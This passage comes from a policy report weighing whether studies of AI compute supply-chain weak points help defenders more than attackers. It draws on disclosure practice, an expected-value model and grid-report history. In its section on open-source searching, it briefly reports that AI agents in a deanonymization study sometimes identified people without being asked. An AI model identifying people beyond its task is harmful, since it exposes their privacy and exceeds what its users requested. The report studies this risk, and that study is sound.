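CISA's criteria for a new sector are equally general. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists four: the sector's assets serve a common function, disruption would be debilitating, existing rules do not manage the risk adequately, and coordination would help. An advocate can argue all four without describing a weakness at any site. Some of the campaign's literature still discusses which targets an adversary would choose, though the criteria do not require it.

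Nobody knows whether the critical infrastructure label would protect much. A critic quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) complained that Washington keeps naming things critical without creating the systems to protect them. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former Homeland Security official Matt Hayden expects at least the most advanced AI models to be covered eventually, but predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads. Bob Kolasky, another former official, told CyberScoop that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

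Montgomery's testimony is also relevant to what happens when analysts keep their findings private. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security suspended an advisory council that gave companies legal protection when they discussed vulnerabilities with the government. Industry leaders then canceled meetings and refused to share a cyber working group's findings. A replacement program began only in July 2026, and Kolasky considers it an open question whether it will work better. CISA had promised Congress that it would release a study of weaknesses in telecommunications but had not done so as of April. It had also written a new risk plan for the communications sector but apparently not put it online, and Montgomery questioned the use of a plan that operators cannot easily find.

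These are good reasons to publish. An author who plans to tell only the defenders needs a channel that reaches them, and an important American one was closed for much of 2025 and 2026. A published general warning also reaches operators whom no agency has thought to invite.

### How much detail did these uses need?

Governance arguably requires information about concentration, capacity and ownership, but rarely about site weaknesses or methods of attack. The export rules, the proposals for a halt and the designation campaign mostly support this, since none of them required explaining how someone could damage a facility.

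Checking companies required more detail about specific sites. In Memphis, observers had to count one kind of equipment at a named site and compare the total with a permit. Anyone testing an Epoch AI estimate needs the images and the count of cooling units, because otherwise they would have to take the final number on trust. Such detail need not describe a weakness.

Protection is the clearest exception. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to have CISA audit the physical, cyber and staff security of AI data centers, which requires identifying vulnerabilities at particular sites. But the operators and CISA are the ones who need the results, and they can use them to write public standards that don't describe any one building. So the claim holds better for public debate than for governance as a whole.

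Real events have supplied plenty of vivid examples, which advocates might say legislators act on while ignoring abstractions. Montgomery described the Iranian drone strikes through their effects on civilians and did not need to explain how anyone could repeat them.

This evidence is biased because it includes only uses that became public. Officials may rely on far more detailed analysis in private, and some of that analysis may have started from an outside study that nobody cited.

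The claim also leaves out location, which is harder to classify than the rest because both a resident checking a data center's permit and an attacker need the address.

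## How can one judge whether a publication helps defenders more than attackers?

Almost any published fact could be misused, so it is more useful to ask whether attackers or defenders gain more from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the offense-defense balance of knowledge. In their framework, the gain to attackers depends on whether they would have had the information anyway and whether they can use it. The gain to defenders depends on how much effort would go into finding a remedy, whether one exists, and whether it would spread.

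The framework counts only effects on security and leaves out export policy, checks on companies and the other uses of compute studies. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore treat its result as only one input to a decision about publishing.

### Would attackers have known, and could they use it?

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that judging counterfactual availability only by the most capable attacker is cherry-picking, because less skilled attackers count too. An intelligence service could work out almost anything in a think tank's report, so publishing it would look harmless if no other attacker were considered. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, suggest two rough tests of whether terrorists already know about a weakness: whether a casual observer could see it, and whether a directed internet search turns it up.

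A concentration map passes both tests, since market shares appear in company filings and the business press. Most individual entries in a site database also pass. The capacity estimates are less readily available, since few attackers would take the trouble to build a model like Epoch AI's.

Security assessments vary most in how much they reveal. An assessment based on general principles, such as screening staff and checking incoming hardware, contains little that a facilities manager doesn't know, but one based on a site tour and interviews with guards may contain facts that no outsider could find without the operator's cooperation.

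The other attacker factor is whether attackers can use the information. Shevlane and Dafoe break this into three parts: whether attackers will read and understand the publication, whether it contains enough to act on, and whether they can use defensive knowledge for attacks. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. The skill level this requires depends on what is published. A scientific insight that only a handful of people could have had helps even very capable attackers, while a ready-made tool helps beginners.

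Anyone can read a concentration map, but it gives an attacker far too little information to act on. A database saves an attacker the work of choosing a target, which helps those who have the means to attack but poor reconnaissance. A detailed security assessment comes closest to providing enough information for an attack, and it is also the easiest to misuse, because a recommendation to protect something implies that it is unprotected now.

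Most terrorist groups would probably ignore all three. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* explains that they favor cheap, reliable methods because a failed operation can expose a whole network. It also warns against dismissing their ability to adapt existing technology, the way Islamic State adapted social media.

### Would defenders act, and is there a fix?

Defenders gain nothing from a warning about something they already know. ASML, for example, already knows that nobody else makes EUV machines. By contrast, Shapiro and Siegel describe officials in one American city who did not understand how much another state's telephone service depended on an exchange in their city until outside analysts told them. A supply chain study can teach both defenders and attackers the most when it reveals obscure dependencies like this one, because neither side knew about them.

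Shapiro and Siegel modeled the resulting race, in which a government and a terrorist group search for weak points at the same time and releasing general information speeds up both searches. The group can stop at any time and attack the best target it has found, but the longer it looks, the more weak points the government will have found and closed. Releasing information helps the government on balance if it searches much faster than the group does. They expect this to be usual, because a government can draw on universities and think tanks while a small underground group has almost no capacity for research.

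One of their examples fits the model well. Two researchers used published performance data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade an American border screening program, a problem its managers had never considered. The researchers also proposed a change that would work even if terrorists knew exactly how the system operated, and the program began adopting a version of it.

The model's assumption that finding a weak point means fixing it does not hold well for chips. Even if a government learns before an attacker does that an industry depends on one supplier, it is no safer until a second supplier exists.

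Private owners can also spend less on protection than society would want. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, would pay to repair it after an attack but probably not for all the neighbors' medical care. Shapiro and Siegel describe how American regulators revised the list of threats that nuclear plant guards must be able to defeat, and left out some weapons that the industry considered too expensive to defend against. Published criticism by congressional auditors helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Cloud companies probably spend too little on protection too, because a site failure harms the banks and clinics that depend on it as well as the company.

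The balance also depends on whether a fix exists. Shevlane and Dafoe's extreme case is nuclear engineering, where a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. In a less extreme case from 2003, a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

The weaknesses described in a security assessment are often the easiest to fix, because the operator can change its own access rules or staff screening. Owners of sites listed in a database can't make them hard to find, but they can harden the buildings, and customers can keep copies of their data elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations expects such steps to reduce the risk even though data centers are physically exposed. The weaknesses shown in a concentration map take the longest to fix, and fixing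 them requires many firms and governments to cooperate.

The detailed security assessment is the most dangerous of the three to publish and the easiest to handle privately. Shapiro and Siegel reach a similar conclusion about what they call target-specific information, because whoever finds the weakness knows whom to tell. The concentration map gives attackers little help, and the people who would have to respond to it are too scattered to brief one by one.

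### Putting the factors into a sum

The factors combine into a simple expected value:

$$V = R - P \times s \times L$$

$V$ is the net effect of publishing on security, and $R$ is the risk that defenders remove by acting. $P$ is the probability that someone will use this kind of information in a successful attack if nobody fixes the weakness. $L$ is the loss from such an attack, and $s$ is the share of the uplift that the attacker could not have got elsewhere.

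Remedy time enters through $R$. Suppose the weakness matters for $H$ years, after which the owner replaces the equipment anyway. If defenders respond with probability $a$ and their fix takes $t$ years, then

$$R = a \times \frac{H - t}{H} \times P \times L$$

The following numbers are invented. The weakness matters for five years, with a 5 percent chance of an attack in that time, and an attack would cost \$10 billion. Half of the uplift is new. Publication gives an 80 percent chance that defenders respond, and they would not respond without it. Only the remedy time differs between the columns.

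| Invented example | Remedy takes four weeks | Remedy takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the period left after the fix | 98.5% | 20% |
| Risk removed, $R$ | \$394 million | \$80 million |
| Added risk from misuse, $P \times s \times L$ | \$250 million | \$250 million |
| Net effect, $V$ | +\$144 million | −\$170 million |

The same publication is worth making in one column and not in the other. Dividing the formula by $P \times L$ gives a rule of thumb: publishing helps security if

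$$a \times \frac{H - t}{H} > s$$

A publication helps defenders more than attackers if the chance that defenders respond, multiplied by the share of the period during which their fix protects anyone, exceeds the share of the attackers' uplift that is new. For a fix that takes four weeks, the new share must be below about 79 percent, so almost any publication passes. For a fix that takes four years, it must be below 16 percent.

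An author can rarely shorten the remedy time but can often reduce $s$. Suppose that, in the four-year example, the author removes details about sites, so that only 10 percent of the uplift is new, and defenders still respond as readily. The added risk falls to \$50 million and the net effect becomes a gain of \$30 million. Removing details that defenders don't need improves the result whatever the values of $P$ and $L$, which nobody knows.

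Researchers who debate whether to release the weights of AI models have argued about $s$ for years, under the name "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) assessed earlier studies of misuse and found that many, taken alone, were insufficient evidence that open models had increased the risk. Its method, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes it, has six steps:

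1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyze the risk that exists without the release.
3. Analyze the existing defenses.
4. Give evidence of the added risk.
5. Analyze how hard that added risk is to defend against.
6. State the uncertainty and the assumptions.

The steps would suit a supply chain study equally well, but evaluators have been slow to adopt them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of AI models still do not systematically compare against what is already available.

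### When several groups hold the same finding

So far the sum has one author. Analysts of AI compute work from much the same public sources, so several groups may reach the same sensitive finding and each decide alone whether to publish. Suppose publication would do net harm, and each of ten groups has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they err independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

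$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is positive. No agent is selfish or has a biased estimate, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent wrongly acts about 16 percent of the time, while the chance that at least one of four agents does so is about half.

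The 65 percent figure holds only if the groups judge independently. Groups that read the same reports and attend the same workshops will often make the same mistake, and if their judgments were identical, the chance would be 10 percent. The real figure for compute researchers is presumably somewhere in between.

Bostrom and colleagues offer three kinds of remedy. First, the groups can pool their data and reasoning, although they may disagree about whether to share a dangerous finding at all. Second, each group can require a bigger margin before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and each of four agents only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Third, the groups can defer to an institution, a majority vote, or a guess at how the vote would go, an approach Bostrom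 and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought."

The curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block an action. If a useful warning needs the consent of ten reviewers and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65 percent.

Groups can also stay silent without a veto. Suppose ten groups all know that an industry depends on a single fragile supplier, and each assumes that another group, or the government, will raise the problem. If that assumption leaves each group with a 5 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that nobody does is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. Extra caution, the remedy for the unilateralist's curse, makes this error worse. A group therefore needs to know whether anyone has warned the defenders before it holds back.

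The obvious objection to letting a majority decide comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and would presumably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that past experience does not clearly favor conformity. But Bostrom and colleagues also argue that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, that independent action may have helped in the past because other pressures against it were too strong, and that science now rewards originality.

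That reply suggests looking at the pressures on each decision-maker. Researchers win attention by publishing. Officials have the opposite incentive, because the public may blame them if attackers strike a place they have written about, even if releasing the information was the right decision on average. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 American homeland security officials, 67 percent said that the use of labels restricting unclassified information had grown since 2000, and only five people said it had fallen. Advising both groups to be more cautious would reduce researchers' bias toward publishing but worsen officials' bias toward withholding.

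### AI that searches and combines open sources

Both $s$ and the size of the Goldilocks zone depend on how much work it takes to assemble scattered facts. AI agents, meaning models that search and use tools on their own, have made some of that work very easy. The best measurements of this are for assembling facts about people rather than buildings.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News. These users had linked their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed everything that directly identified them. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67 percent), and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between \$1 and \$4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. The test was easier than real life, because people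 who link their profiles have made little effort to hide.

The agents used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at lower cost, and Lermen and colleagues conclude that the "practical obscurity" that once protected people has gone. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents re-identified 79.2 percent of people in the sparsest version of a well-known test using film ratings, compared with 56.0 percent for a classical matching method. In another test, the agents sometimes identified people without being asked. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) calls the underlying mechanism the "mosaic effect", another name for the aggregation effect.

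The analogy between people and facilities is limited because people leave traces all over the internet, while most of a building's weaknesses never appear there. It is also hard to say how well agents do at investigations in general. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, found that researchers had tested such agents only on benign tasks, using private sets of questions, and that no shared benchmark existed.

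Cheap searches by AI agents weaken one common argument for restraint. *Protecting Sensitive Information* argues that the open literature holds too many assessments of infrastructure weaknesses, and that authors could show more restraint without any legal limits on speech. If an agent can rebuild an assessment for a few dollars, withholding it does little to stop attackers. It may still deprive defenders of a warning, which they need more if attackers are finding the weaknesses themselves.

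Easy compilation also lets less skilled attackers benefit from aggregation. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that people are more likely to use information when it is easier to access, even if it is available elsewhere, and reports that ISIS has given its supporters a guide to AI tools. Another article in CTC Sentinel (2026) finds limited evidence that generative AI has significantly improved what terrorists can do, and regards many of the feared uses as hypothetical. The two claims are compatible if, as the record of attacks suggests, most attackers lacked skill or will rather than information.

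In the formula, AI lowers $s$ for lists and tables. It may raise $s$ for an expert's judgment about which dependency matters most, or for facts learned on a site visit, because an agent can explain these to a novice who would once have given up on the report. Lermen and colleagues drew a similar line. They published their results and outlined their method, but withheld the agent, the exact prompts and the tool settings.

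Authors can also use AI to make a crude estimate of $s$, by asking an agent to produce the finding from open sources and seeing whether it succeeds. However, authors know what they are looking for and may steer the agent toward it without meaning to. A failure is also weak evidence, because next year's agent will be better.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The least reliable number is $s$, because it averages over a population of attackers that nobody has listed. About seven recorded attacks or campaigns are far too few to show how many groups are in the Goldilocks zone for a given study. Even one capable group that lacked exactly this information could make a small $s$ large. Researchers have measured how often a second person finds the same software flaw, but a supply chain author has to argue from what past attackers seem to have needed.

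Estimates of the loss, $L$, are also guesses. $L$ drops out of the rule of thumb only because the example assumes that the fix prevents exactly the loss that misuse would cause, which is often not the case. Shapiro and Siegel show that protecting one target can send attackers to another, which the defenders may value more. A fix can also prevent more than the loss from misuse. A second supplier, for example, protects against earthquakes and export bans as well as sabotage, so the formula understates the case for publishing a concentration map. An author also needs an estimate of $L$ to weigh security against the benefits for governance, as does a government deciding whether a new factory costing billions is worth it.

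Benefits can also arrive late. The four-year remedy failed the test because the equipment had only one year of use left when the fix arrived. If the equipment stayed in service for 15 years, the left side of the rule would be $0.8 \times 11/15$, or about 59 percent, and publishing would pass. Five and 15 years are both defensible assumptions for different parts of the supply chain, because a chip generation lasts a few years, whereas a power connection or a factory building lasts much longer. Since the choice of period can change the result, an author should state it openly along with the other assumptions.

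Finally, the formula covers only one publication at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing a whole line of research, because later work can remove the obstacle that made the first paper harmless. Similarly, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a comparison made on the day of release does not establish how much harm may follow. For compute, the most likely failure is that one author publishes a list of sites with their capacities, and a year later an unconnected author publishes an assessment that identifies the weaknesses of a particular design. Each publication passes the test on its own, but an AI agent can combine them in minutes.

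## Does the disclosure practice of software security carry over to weaknesses that cannot be patched?

Some of software security's disclosure practice carries over. Software researchers have argued about publishing weaknesses for more than thirty years, and most now practice some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw, then tells the public after a fix or a deadline. This practice developed for flaws that one company is responsible for and can repair within months, and few weaknesses in the AI compute supply chain are of that kind. The more instructive cases are flaws in locks, transit cards, factory controllers and processors that nobody could repair quickly.

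### From report to publication

Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, follows one of the stricter versions of this practice. As Google Project Zero (2019) describes it, a researcher sends the responsible company or open-source project a detailed technical report, with notice of a 90-day deadline. The recipient normally acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw, writes a patch and ships it to users. If the patch arrives in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so people can install it, then makes its file on the flaw public. If no patch arrives, it publishes on day 90 anyway, unless the developer commits to shipping one within the next two weeks, in which case it grants an extension. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

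Google (2015) chose its 90-day deadline as a middle course among those set by other organizations, not by calculation. Those deadlines ranged from 45 days at CERT, a coordination center for security flaws, to 120 days at the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers. Google set a deadline because its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and many fixes had taken over six months or never come. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of Project Zero's findings before the deadline ran out.

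eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* recounts that in January 2015 Google published a flaw in Microsoft software two days before the patch was due, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that Google's timetable might harm its customers. The following month, Google introduced a two-week extension to its disclosure deadline.

Another of Project Zero's rules would work badly outside software. If a vendor says it will not fix a flaw, the team publishes the details immediately. This stops companies from burying reports, and it makes sense when the vendor could fix the flaw. But if an owner can't fix a weakness, the rule would release the most dangerous findings first.

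### The argument for publishing at once

Advocates of full disclosure want everyone to get the details of a flaw immediately. In the 1990s many of them posted to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, partly because vendors ignored private reports. They argued that criminals often knew about a flaw already, and that users who heard about it could at least switch off the affected program. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, replied in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that the people who wrote that year's most damaging worms had relied on instructions researchers had published.

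Software security offers evidence both for and against disclosure. Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on undisclosed software flaws. They identified 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. So capable attackers already knew of these flaws, and publication brought in many others. Publication also put pressure on vendors. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

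Most published flaws still go unused. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help. That is 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier 2024) quotes a finding by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that attackers have most success exploiting flaws within two years of disclosure. Software makers have usually issued a patch long before then. Setting up a second supplier for a chipmaking input might take longer than two years, in which case attackers would have their most successful period before the remedy was in place.

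Project Zero defends its disclosure deadline on the grounds that it usually publishes only one of the several flaws an attack requires. An attacker skilled enough to supply the others could have used a different flaw instead, and if a patch is missing at the deadline, one tends to follow soon after. This reasoning depends on flaws being plentiful and interchangeable. Chokepoints are scarce by definition, so an attacker who learns of one may gain information that nothing else could replace.

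### When governments keep a flaw secret

Intelligence agencies and police look for software flaws too, because an unpatched flaw lets them into a target's computer. The United States handles these flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the value of using a flaw against the value of having it patched. Clary (2017) notes in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that the process first became public after allegations that the National Security Agency (NSA) had kept quiet about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that protects much of the web's traffic. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, the agencies must reconsider each flaw they keep at least once a year.

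Much of the decision depends on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. In 2017 two studies gave very different answers.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the research organization RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records from a private group that had built 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public through someone else's work. This happened to 0.87 percent of the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.7 percent in a typical year, and 40 percent over the full 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

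Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Their data covered more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. The overall rate was 12.7 percent, with 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. Within three months, roughly the length of Project Zero's deadline, the Chrome and Android rates were 9.5 and 20.2 percent, more than ten times RAND's rate.

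The first version of the paper behind the higher estimate counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had produced, and correcting this lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. That version also suggested that flaws the American government kept secret, and other people then rediscovered, might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws that attackers were caught using each year. The revision dropped this estimate because nobody outside the agencies knows what they hold.

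Most of the remaining gap probably comes from who was looking for the flaws. People who report flaws in Chrome examine the same code, often with similar tools and for the same cash rewards. RAND's group wanted flaws that would be useful in operations, and it may have searched where few others did. Neither study's data could include cases where a second finder kept a flaw secret, which Clary points out are the cases critics of government secrecy care about most.

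The chance that others will rediscover a finding about the compute supply chain depends on how many people are searching in the same place. Rediscovery is likely for a conclusion drawn from company filings and much less likely for something noticed during a site visit.

### Locks, transit cards and factory controllers

*Cryptology and Physical Security* (2003), by Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Labs, described the master-key weakness that Shevlane and Dafoe use to illustrate an expensive remedy. AT&T alerted law enforcement agencies and described possible defenses, but warned that there was no simple solution. Locksmiths objected that Blaze had exposed a trade secret. Some of them said the trade had known of the weakness for years, which supported Blaze's case for publishing, because the building owners who bore the risk and could have chosen other locks still did not know.

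A similar dispute reached a Dutch court in 2008. Researchers at Radboud University had found that the Mifare Classic, a chip made by NXP, offered little protection. Transit systems used it in fare cards, including London's Oyster card, and Dutch government offices used it in entry passes. The researchers told the Dutch government and NXP in March and scheduled their paper for a conference in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop publication, arguing that its customers could not replace their systems in time.

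In July the judge refused to block publication, mainly on grounds of freedom of expression. He held that any damage to NXP came from selling a flawed chip, not from the paper describing it. The paper appeared as planned. London began issuing Oyster cards with a stronger chip at the end of 2009, more than a year later, and older cards stayed in use for years. The seven months' notice was useful mainly because it let government offices tighten their entry checks by other means.

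In 2013 an English court ruled the other way and, at Volkswagen's request, temporarily banned a paper by researchers from Birmingham and Nijmegen about a chip that prevents car theft. The paper came out two years later with one sentence removed. In granting the ban, the judge gave weight to the number of cars at risk and to the doubtful origin of some software the researchers had used. A court might likewise have less sympathy for an author who works from leaked documents about a data center than for one who works from permits.

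Industrial control systems, which run factories, water plants and power networks, are slow to fix because their owners can't easily stop them. Another RAND report found that their makers issue minor software updates every 178 days on average, compared with every 20 days for mobile phones. Researchers have both held back findings and pressed makers for fixes. In May 2011 Dillon Beresford of the testing firm NSS Labs canceled a talk on flaws in Siemens controllers after Siemens and the Department of Homeland Security explained what an attack might do. He gave the talk in August, after Siemens had released some fixes.

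In January 2012 the security firm Digital Bond published flaws in several makers' controllers without warning the makers first. Its founder, Dale Peterson, argued that the industry had known for a decade that its products lacked basic protections, and that private reports would change nothing. Publishing the flaws did not change much either. Ten years later the security company Forescout listed 56 flaws in products from ten makers and attributed them to the same habit of leaving protections out of the design. This is only one industry, but its experience suggests that publicity can't force a quick remedy when customers would have to replace equipment that still works.

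The closest case to AI compute is a pair of processor flaws called Spectre and Meltdown, which affected most modern computers, including those in data centers. Project Zero reported them in mid-2017 and eventually allowed 216 days before publication, the longest extension it has granted. The flaws were in the design of the chips, so the makers could only limit the danger with software, which made computers somewhat slower, and change later designs. Operating system makers and large cloud companies also had to know, and the number of people who knew grew until the news leaked about a week early. Intel had reportedly told some large customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. CERT, which had not been told in advance, at first advised people to replace their processors, then withdrew the advice.

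Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen embargoes (agreed periods of secrecy) with many members lead to leaks and slower patches. A warning about the compute supply chain would usually require an embargo with many members.

### AI and the 90-day clock

AI systems now find flaws faster than people can repair them. In June 2026, 21 organizations reported about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight.

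Many of these projects depend on a few volunteers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, Stanley (2026) described his project's process as "bursting at the seams" even with embargoes of up to 90 days. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, since someone else's model will find it too. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, added that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws while they were still under embargo. ROI AI (2026), a company in the discussion, objected that immediate publication would put more pressure on maintainers and help attackers.

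Both sides have identified a real problem, but faster rediscovery is a reason to shorten embargoes, while an overwhelmed maintainer needs longer ones. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy is meant to address both problems. It sets a target of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, and limits the pace of reports to what maintainers can absorb. OpenAI, whose *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its AI agents find in other people's software, has said it leaves its timelines open-ended by default.

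Finders also have more trouble keeping to a deadline when most of the flaws remain open. VulnCheck, quoting a 90-day version of Anthropic's policy, counted ten findings that had passed the deadline without publication and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions for compelling security reasons, and publishing details of unpatched flaws in volunteer projects might well be one. A deadline works as an incentive only if the recipient has spare capacity and is choosing to use it elsewhere. Chip manufacturers that already sell everything they can make are in much the same position as the volunteers, with little capacity to spare.

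### Announcing a weakness without naming it

In December 2026 the two companies faced a weakness that would take years to repair everywhere. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, which made the discoveries public in general terms on December 2. Three days later the companies confirmed them in a joint statement that named no algorithm (Anthropic, 2026). They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings.

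The companies did urge everyone to switch to the government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The advice to switch is the same whichever algorithm is weak, so most defenders lose little by not knowing which one it is. Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings of the same sort because they affected no system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) named the two algorithms attacked and described the findings in detail.

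Attackers still learned from the December announcement that a search would succeed. The companies answered that other laboratories are also advancing and that an early warning gives defenders time. That is a reasonable bet, but it depends on defenders moving faster than the rivals the announcement alerted.

The vagueness caused confusion. In one notice the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat, but in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day it found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting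 warnings that rattled markets. The companies did not say whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was affected, so bitcoin owners had to guess.

The Rupture Brief also objected that two companies and a few officials now hold this knowledge privately. A more specific problem is that the companies and officials announced no date for releasing it. Since 2025, Project Zero has run a trial in which it announces which product is affected and when the 90 days expire within about a week of a report, but withholds the technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Naming the product may reveal too much in cryptography, since rivals could use it to work out where to look. Announcing a date for reviewing the secrecy would have revealed far less.

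### What transfers to compute, and what does not

The practice of notifying those who can act carries over, but the recipients change. For a chokepoint, they include customers who might hold more stock, rival firms that might enter the market, and governments that might pay them to. Briefing them all in secret would probably lead to a leak, as it did with Spectre and Meltdown. Project Zero's alerts are a better model, because Willis designed them for downstream companies that depend on a fix they can't make themselves.

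Disclosure deadlines carry over in part. In software, a deadline pushes the vendor to fix the flaw and limits how long the public goes uninformed. A new factory cannot be built in 90 days, but a deadline can still require a reply, a temporary safeguard such as a larger stockpile, or a decision about whether to act at all. The yearly review in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process shows how to limit secrecy when there is no repair date.

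Secrecy also loses value over a long remedy time. If RAND's rate of 5.7 percent a year applied and stayed constant, the chance that someone else would find a weakness during a four-year remedy would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^4 \approx 0.21$$

compared with under 1 percent during a typical 90-day embargo. The true figure for supply chains could be far from this, since nobody has measured it, and AI has probably raised it for anything that public documents reveal.

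A fix to an AI compute supply chain, unlike a software patch, cannot be assumed to end the danger. Project Zero publishes full details 30 days after a patch because the details help others build safer software and most users have had time to update. In a supply chain, a new supplier might meet only part of demand, and an exposed building stays in the same place, so site details can remain sensitive long after the owner has responded.

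The assumption that a single vendor is responsible for the fix fails most clearly for chokepoints. A software company gains nothing from a flaw in its product and can usually be shamed into fixing it. When only one company makes an essential machine, its customers have the weakness, while the company profits from being the sole supplier and has little reason to help them find another.

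## What happened when studies of weak points in power grids and food supply were published or held back?

Power grids and food supplies resemble the AI compute supply chain more than software does. Private companies own most of the equipment, fixing it takes money and construction work, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the fix. Four American disputes between 2005 and 2015 concerned studies of such systems. No one has publicly traced an attack to any of these studies. There is also little evidence that publication led to repairs, and the best-documented harm came from delaying one study's release by five years.

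### A grid report held for five years

The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study how terrorists might attack the American power grid and how to limit the damage. An 18-member committee from universities, utilities, state government and industry groups began work in the fall of 2004, relying on public sources. In the preface to the resulting report, *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), the committee's chair, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the members wanted decision makers to understand the problem well enough to act, without giving terrorists a "cookbook", so they were "intentionally vague about some specific vulnerabilities". The chapters on weaknesses end with general conclusions, and the recommendations cover protection, recovery, keeping essential services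 going, and research.

The committee finished in the fall of 2007 and expected to publish by the end of the year. Its contract required it to send the report to DHS first for a security review. In August 2008 DHS classified the whole report. The committee believed the text contained nothing restricted, and the council asked DHS for the guidance behind the decision but did not receive it. In August 2010 the council formally requested a new review. Two years later DHS approved all but several pages for publication, and readers with a security clearance can see those pages. The report came out in November 2012.

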